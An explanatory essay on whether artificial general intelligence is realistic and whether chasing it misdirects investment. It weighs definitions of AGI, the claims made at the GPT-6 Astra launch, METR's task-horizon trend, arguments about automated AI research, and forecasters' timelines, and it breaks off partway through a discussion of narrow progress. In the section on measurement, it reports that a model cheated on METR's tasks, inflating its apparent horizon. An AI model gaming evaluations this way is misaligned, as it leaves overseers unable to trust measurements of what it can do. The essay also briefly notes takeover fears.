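# Is artificial general intelligence an unrealistic goal, and does pursuing it misdirect AI investment?

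## What does the claim say, and what does it mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of mental work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess. Several large AI companies, including OpenAI, have made AGI their stated goal, and they and their backers spend enormous sums pursuing it. Some researchers and critics think the goal is unrealistic and that pursuing it misdirects money and talent. Others expect AGI within a few years. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said that AGI was already here.

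The debate is mostly about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a text, then train it further to answer questions, reason and act. A model works as an agent when it takes many steps by itself to finish a task, such as opening web pages or running programs. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scaling means improving models by making them larger and using more data and computing power, and it accounts for much of the expense. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September announcements, on more than 100,000 processors at its site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

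### Five claims in one

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has been making the critics' case for years. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, put the investment so far at roughly half a trillion dollars and called the premise behind it unlikely to succeed. That is a judgement about technology and a judgement about money in the same breath. Spelled out, the full argument has five parts:

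1. AI progress is narrow: systems get better at particular tasks, not at thinking in general.
2. AI works mainly in controlled environments, where the goal is clear, the rules stay put and someone can check the result.
3. AGI is therefore an unrealistic goal.
4. The AGI goal steers money: companies and investors spend differently because of it.
5. That money would do more good elsewhere.

Tests on actual systems can provide evidence about whether progress is narrow and whether it depends on controlled settings. Whether AGI is realistic is a matter of forecasting. The claim that the goal steers money is about cause and effect, which is hard to establish here. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. He may be right, but companies that talk about AGI also have products to sell, and some of the money would have come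 for the products alone.

The last claim, that the money would do more good elsewhere, is a comparison, and a little notation shows what it requires. Let *p* be the amount by which some spending raises the chance of AGI, *V* the value of AGI if it comes, and *S* the value of whatever the effort produces along the way. Let *A* be the value of the same money in its best realistic alternative use, which economists call the opportunity cost. The money would do more good elsewhere exactly when

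*A* > *pV* + *S*.

Even if AGI is out of reach, so that *p* is zero, the critic still has to show that *A* is larger than *S*. A company might spend $10 billion pursuing AGI and never get near it, but build programming tools along the way that are worth $12 billion to their users. If the best alternative was worth $11 billion, pursuing AGI was the better use of the money even though the goal was unreachable. Money withdrawn from AGI also wouldn't automatically go to medicine or schools, since investors might spend it on office towers instead.

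Now suppose AGI is feasible and will arrive in 2035. Five companies could each build data centres for it in 2027, duplicate one another's research, and scrap the chips long before 2035. For any one of them, *p* is close to zero because its rivals would have built AGI anyway, and a vaccine programme could easily have been a better use of the money. Someone who expects AGI to be dangerous will also treat *V* as negative, so for them the spending is worse if AGI is feasible. A critic can therefore be wrong that AGI is unrealistic but right that pursuing it misdirects investment, or the reverse.

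### How strong is "unrealistic"?

A person who calls AGI unrealistic may mean that no machine could ever have it, whatever the method. This is the hardest version of the claim to establish, because it has to hold even for methods nobody has thought of yet.

Or the person may mean that present methods, chiefly the scaling of large language models, will not produce AGI. Marcus, the best-known critic of the AGI companies, holds a view of this kind. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that he argued at a conference in December 2025 that language models were not delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would, but that AGI could. If his argument succeeds, it is a reason to move money from language models to other AI research, some of which would also aim at AGI.

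The mildest version of the claim is that AGI is possible, perhaps even on the present path, but not soon. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Hassabis's forecast of "three to five years" on these grounds. It argues that confident predictions have failed since the 1950s, and that Hassabis did not sound sure he had a full list of the missing capabilities. For investors, the length of the delay matters. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of benefit that arrives in five years is worth about 62 cents today, and one that arrives in twenty years is worth about 15 cents. Delay therefore weakens the case for spending now, but the case can still hold if *V* is large enough.

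### Where people set the bar

All of this depends on what counts as AGI. People define it so differently that two of them can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI already exists.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd traces the term to about 2007 and to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a contrast with narrow AI. Goertzel belonged to a small community that hoped to revive the field's old ambition of building thinking machines. He told Musser that talking about such machines at the time got you taken for "a nutcase". He did not tie the idea to human performance, which he considers "an arbitrary point" that machines would pass as they improved.

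OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must work without much supervision, and they must do better than people, not just as well, at most of the work that an economy pays for. The charter doesn't limit this to mental work, so nursing and plumbing count. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft added a financial test of about $100 billion in returns to early investors.

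Other definitions start from the human mind. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *'It's Soon'*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the scale preferred by Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond that. Under Legg's proposed test for AGI, a system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams with access to every detail of the system must fail to find a weak spot after months of searching.

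*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others, offers a more measurable definition: AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from a standard psychological theory of intelligence and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with the worst gaps in long-term memory. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds benchmarks, emphasizes learning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does, so a model could know a great deal and still not qualify.

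At the other end of the range, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years ago. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made the case in a 2023 essay, and Musser gives the reasoning. Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next word. To do it well, the model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world. It can then do things nobody trained it to do, so its possible uses are open-ended. On this view, that makes it general even if it has faults.

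One objection is that people who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, so language and thought are separable in humans, and mastering one need not bring the other. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than people are and would learn and reason better after reading far less, whereas current models consume the internet and vast computing power. Bach's complaint is fair, but it concerns how well and how efficiently the models do things, not whether they do a great many different things.

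Distinguishing generality from level removes much of the confusion. Generality is the number of different tasks a system can do, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman in level, since nobody multiplies as fast, but has almost no generality. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. Todd, drawing on a 2023 paper by Legg and others at Google DeepMind, adds that both scales are continuous, so any threshold for AGI is partly a choice. The DeepMind paper defines several, including "competent AGI", which does as well as the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI", which does as well as the 90th percentile.

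Agüera y Arcas defines AGI by generality alone. Hassabis requires both generality and human-level performance, and many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence. The distinction between generality and level also matters for the charge that AI progress is narrow, because a record score on one hard test is evidence about a model's level, not its generality. A model also has no single level. It may be superhuman at recalling facts and worse than a child at something else, a pattern researchers call jagged.

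### September 2026

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra put all these definitions to work within a week.

Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had lost enthusiasm for the term well before then. In early 2025 he was eager to say that AGI looked imminent, but by that August he was calling the term not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). The principles he published for the company in 2026 gave AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter did, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he then described AGI as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast due out on 1 September.

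Two days after that date, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." The model's main new ability was operating a computer much as a person does, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and design programs. Brockman hedged his claim heavily. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) sets that remark beside the company's looser definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras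 Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) pointed out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that Huang used the same post to promise 400,000 more processors. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem than this financial interest, which does not make the claim false. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that in March Huang had said AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but that he left this test out of his September post. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and expected laboratories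 to start slowing down voluntarily.

Investors mostly did not treat the news as a sign of AGI. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, while CoreWeave, whose fortunes are closely tied to OpenAI's, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor gauge of whether markets expect AGI. If markets expected AGI to speed up growth, real interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth, but Astra's release had hardly shifted them.

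Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he fully expected someone to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also doubted that any single test for AGI could exist, because AGI is supposed to be general. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the definitions. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Without a stable definition, she argued, the public evidence could not show that Astra was AGI.

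Johnson is right about that, but her point applies equally to those who call AGI unrealistic, because nobody can show that it is without saying what would count as AGI. The solution is to consider each definition separately.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of tasks, at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | On this view the models of 2023 met it too |
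| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI's looser phrase) | Nobody can tell | The phrase leaves open which humans, and at what |
| Able to create a billion-dollar company (Huang, in March) | Not shown | No one had produced such a company when Huang made his announcement |
| Typical human cognitive tasks, with no weak spot after months of searching (Legg's minimal AGI) | Not shown | At launch nobody had had months to search |
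| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it (ARC Prize) | Not shown | ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No | Astra still fails a good share of ordinary computer tasks, and physical work counts as well |
| The full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | No | In October Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away |

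Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, invoked the definition in OpenAI's charter when reporting the launch of GPT-6-Astra. OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* that "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." But Franzen also reports OpenAI's own result on part of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. Astra scored 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7%, at about 75 minutes. That is a clear advance, but it is a long way from outperforming people at most paid work. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reviewed the public evidence the day after the launch and found major advances in agency, rapid learning and persistent reasoning, but no proof that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

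Astra nearly solved ARC Prize's newest benchmark when it ran with OpenAI's own supporting software. The foundation was still cautious about the result because the worlds in that test are small and have fixed rules and goals. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already objected to earlier claims more generally in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

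A weak enough definition of AGI allows the conclusion that it already exists. The consultancy Forrester reached that conclusion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), using a definition published 13 months earlier. Under that definition, the first stage of AGI is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which most people would call narrow AI.

The argument about investment depends on the demanding definitions of AGI. As Todd explains, AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive, as other tools have. AI that could do nearly everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and it could also take over research, including research on AI itself. The largest hopes and fears about AGI rest on that prospect. Machines may well have been general since 2023, as Agüera y Arcas argues, but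 that kind of generality did not by itself supply the extra workforce.

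## Why do many researchers and companies expect AGI soon?

People who expect AGI within a few years rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is growing exponentially, and a few more years of this growth would let them complete projects that take people months. The second is that AI will soon take over AI research itself, and progress will then speed up.

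### Measuring progress in hours

The trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR assembled a large set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they could. The length of each task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR lacks reliable timings. METR then has an AI agent try every task six times.

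Agents do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. With *b* = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 3 hours.

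A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

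METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. In January, she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months and reports that METR's November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. Other estimates are close. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months in the early years and about three since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), two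 members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose 4 and 4.5 months.

Take four months. Three doublings fit into a year, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the horizon grows eightfold. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that makes 96 hours in February 2027, or twelve working days, and 768 hours a year later. Small disagreements about the doubling time turn into large ones about the result:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 50% horizon in February 2028 |
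|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 3,072 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 768 hours, between four and five months |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 129 hours, a little over three weeks |

The chart has persuaded so many people because, if the faster trends continue, within two years an agent could do several months of skilled work without help, which would make it very different from today's tools.

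### What the projection takes for granted

The projection assumes, first, that growth continues at the same rate. METR found that an exponential curve fit its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. METR declines to fit an S-curve because tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. So the data cannot rule out a ceiling or show where it might be.

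Another reason to expect a slowdown is that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training rewards the successful ones. A company can quickly raise the share of its computing spending that goes to reinforcement learning when that share is low, but not past 100%. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the share is sizeable.

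The projection also treats every doubling of task length as an equally big step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that it fails for short tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. The result therefore casts more doubt on the part of the trend where models progressed from two-minute to half-hour tasks than on the part that matters for 2028.

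METR warns that its time horizon figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes this to the task set, in which only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Even for Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. Cheating added to the uncertainty in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer tasks, but the human times for these are estimates.

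METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who knows the project. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The AI agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the trend implies.

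Todd (2026) has a good reply to this objection in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. Models can be worse at tasks where success is hard to check and still improve at them, and he finds that they are improving rapidly. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which measures how closely models' scores for the arguments agree with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. If messy tasks are only a couple of years behind, as Todd thinks, the objection suggests that AGI will arrive somewhat later but doesn't refute the case for it. However, his evidence comes largely from benchmarks, so the objection partly applies to it too.

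Finally, no one knows what horizon would amount to AGI. The AI Futures Project used METR's trend to forecast an easier milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

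The trend is good evidence that AI will soon handle much longer software tasks. Expecting AGI soon requires a further argument, usually that AI will automate research.

### If AI does the research

In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues ask whether automating AI research and development (R&D) could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and researchers from Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on software improvements because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. Their argument has five premises.

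*AI already does much of the work of building AI.* Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An automated system has also generated research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

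*AI may soon do most AI research.* Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it is almost entirely digital, has many clear measures of success, and is work that AI companies know well and have a strong commercial reason to automate. Citing METR's trend, they say AI may be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They consider full automation in the next few years a serious possibility but do not predict it.

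*The automated workforce would number in the millions.* OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to a working day, so OpenAI's daily output equals the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate being ten times too high or too low. Even the low end, two million, is far more than the few thousand researchers that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

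*This workforce would improve AI faster than improvements get harder to find.* Here the paper has a small model. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation the AI does the research, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1. Historical data on three areas of AI research suggest values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress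 is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth takes about five weeks.

The data behind this startling result are rather weak. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, where progress would fade instead. Computing power was also growing fast while researchers collected the data, so some of the apparent return to research may be a return to bigger computers. Chan and colleagues point this out, along with reasons *r* could be higher than estimated.

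*Nothing else stops the process first.* Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and it is unclear whether those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Internet text will also soon run short. In mathematics and programming, developers work around this by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. AI research gives similarly quick feedback, but biology often does not. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which. Training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers there are.

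Even if all five premises hold, the immediate result is AI that excels at AI research. Chan and colleagues think such systems could rapidly overtake human experts in most fields, but they say AI might become superhuman in areas like mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally. They describe the explosion as a coherent possibility that fits the evidence so far, but don't claim to have shown that it will happen.

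### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the evidence that could settle the matter is inside the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of it, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

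METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's plainest summary, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

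The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's ratio may be higher because its earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later jump, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

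METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but that does not mean the company improves its models twice as fast.

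Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal where its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions most weaken METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed to be holding Anthropic back. That finding bears directly on the last premise of Chan and colleagues. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), so outsiders have to take the finding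 on trust.

METR also compared the public and private versions of an August document from Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

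Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, so it had reason to welcome news of rapid progress. But such news also makes regulation more likely. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. The finding deserves weight, and it surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

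The assessment supports the claim that AI now speeds up AI research, but it is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop. After one year, a single jump to a faster pace looks much like the start of an explosion, although Anthropic's newest unreleased models led METR to think a lasting change more likely than a one-time jump. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" there.

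### Bottlenecks and the missing roadmap

The day before METR published, six academics replied to Chan and colleagues in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless". They also say Chan and colleagues predicted that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, which overstates what Chan and colleagues wrote, but their main objections don't depend on that.

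Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress depends on improvements in model design, hardware, data sources and training environments. Any of these could become a bottleneck, and so could the lack of an idea nobody has had yet, such as a future discovery in cognitive science. They discuss computing power and data at length, but a missing idea is harder to reason about because nobody can say what it is or how long it will take to find.

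A single bottleneck can limit how much AI speeds up the development of new models. Suppose that AI does 55% of the work between one model and the next 12 times faster, measured by the time that work used to take, and that the other 45% does not speed up. The whole cycle then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half as long, which is roughly the doubling of speed that METR found. Even if AI did its part instantly, the cycle would still take 45% of the original time, so the total speed-up would be only about 2.2 times. To go much further, AI would have to take over the slow part too. These shares are invented, but they show that the speed-up could reach a doubling and then stall, so finding no bottleneck at twice the speed does not prove there will be none at ten times.

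Hattiangadi and colleagues also argue that nobody has a roadmap to AGI, since anyone who knew how to build it would have done so already. That is true of every invention before it exists, just as nobody in 1900 knew how to build a working aeroplane. The lack of a roadmap is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it does little to show whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Recent AI progress has not depended on a roadmap. Developers set up a training process without knowing how the finished model will do what it does, and many abilities have appeared that nobody planned.

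They then ask, if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, "why think that the machines we build will be able to do so?" This doesn't hold as a general principle. Programmers who could never beat a grandmaster wrote programs that did, and AI has solved mathematical problems that mathematicians could not. The machines also wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people at first. If a good human researcher could eventually find the missing idea, millions of equally good automated researchers might well find it sooner, even if they duplicated much of each other's work.

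Chess games have winners and proofs are either valid or not, so a machine can check whether it is improving at them. It is less obvious how a machine would check whether a new research direction is promising. METR's November update offers some support for this worry. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Todd points to a benchmark of research taste, in which models design experiments and score higher if they reach good results with less computing power. Improvement on that benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. But someone had to decide in advance what counted as a good result, which is part of research taste.

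The reply is weakest in its conclusion. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that bottlenecks make near-term AGI "highly uncertain", then conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AGI catastrophe should be "vanishingly slim". That doesn't follow, because someone who doesn't know whether a bottleneck lies ahead shouldn't be confident either that AGI is close or that it is far off. The reply's objections are a good answer to anyone who is sure of AGI by 2028, but they don't show that AGI is unrealistic.

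### Who expects what, and when

Forecasters give different dates partly because they are forecasting different things. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives one of the earliest dates, but for a modest target. The Decoder reported that he has long given roughly even odds that "minimal AGI", the lowest level on his scale, will exist by 2028. His colleague Demis Hassabis requires AGI to match the full range of human abilities. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis narrowed his forecast in 2026 to two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. A system could qualify as minimal AGI and still be far from passing this test.

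The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numbers in February and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

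At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and by April it was mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

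Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence comes in, but this revision relies heavily on one estimate for one company, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 and most of the best evidence redacted. A figure near 1.3 would have given the forecasters far less reason to revise. The milestone is also narrower than AGI, because a system could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still fail Legg's test.

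Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Most of these people have a stake in their forecasts. Legg and Hassabis help run Google DeepMind, whose stated purpose is to build AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company declared AGI close in September and set up an institute to study what comes next. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it campaigns for regulation to slow AI down, and its reputation depends on a scenario with a year in its title. Christiano's call for a pause is more urgent if AGI is near. Predicting AGI soon can thus help both people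 who want money for AI and people who want to restrain it. Company insiders do have one real advantage, since they can see models the public cannot. METR is one of the few outsiders to have seen data on such models, and Anthropic has not published most of its best evidence.

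## Is AI's progress narrow?

A language model that translates, writes software and explains tax law is not narrow in the way a chess program is, so critics have changed their argument. They now say that such a model has a very large number of separate skills, that each took an enormous amount of training, and that adding more will never produce general intelligence. If they are right, companies will have to pay for separate training on each new kind of work, and record benchmark scores do not bring them much closer to a system that can handle work it wasn't trained on.

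### Having skills and acquiring them

The AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, gave this argument its standard form in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can make a system almost as good as they like at a given game by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. The system's results at that game will then reveal little about how it would cope with anything else.

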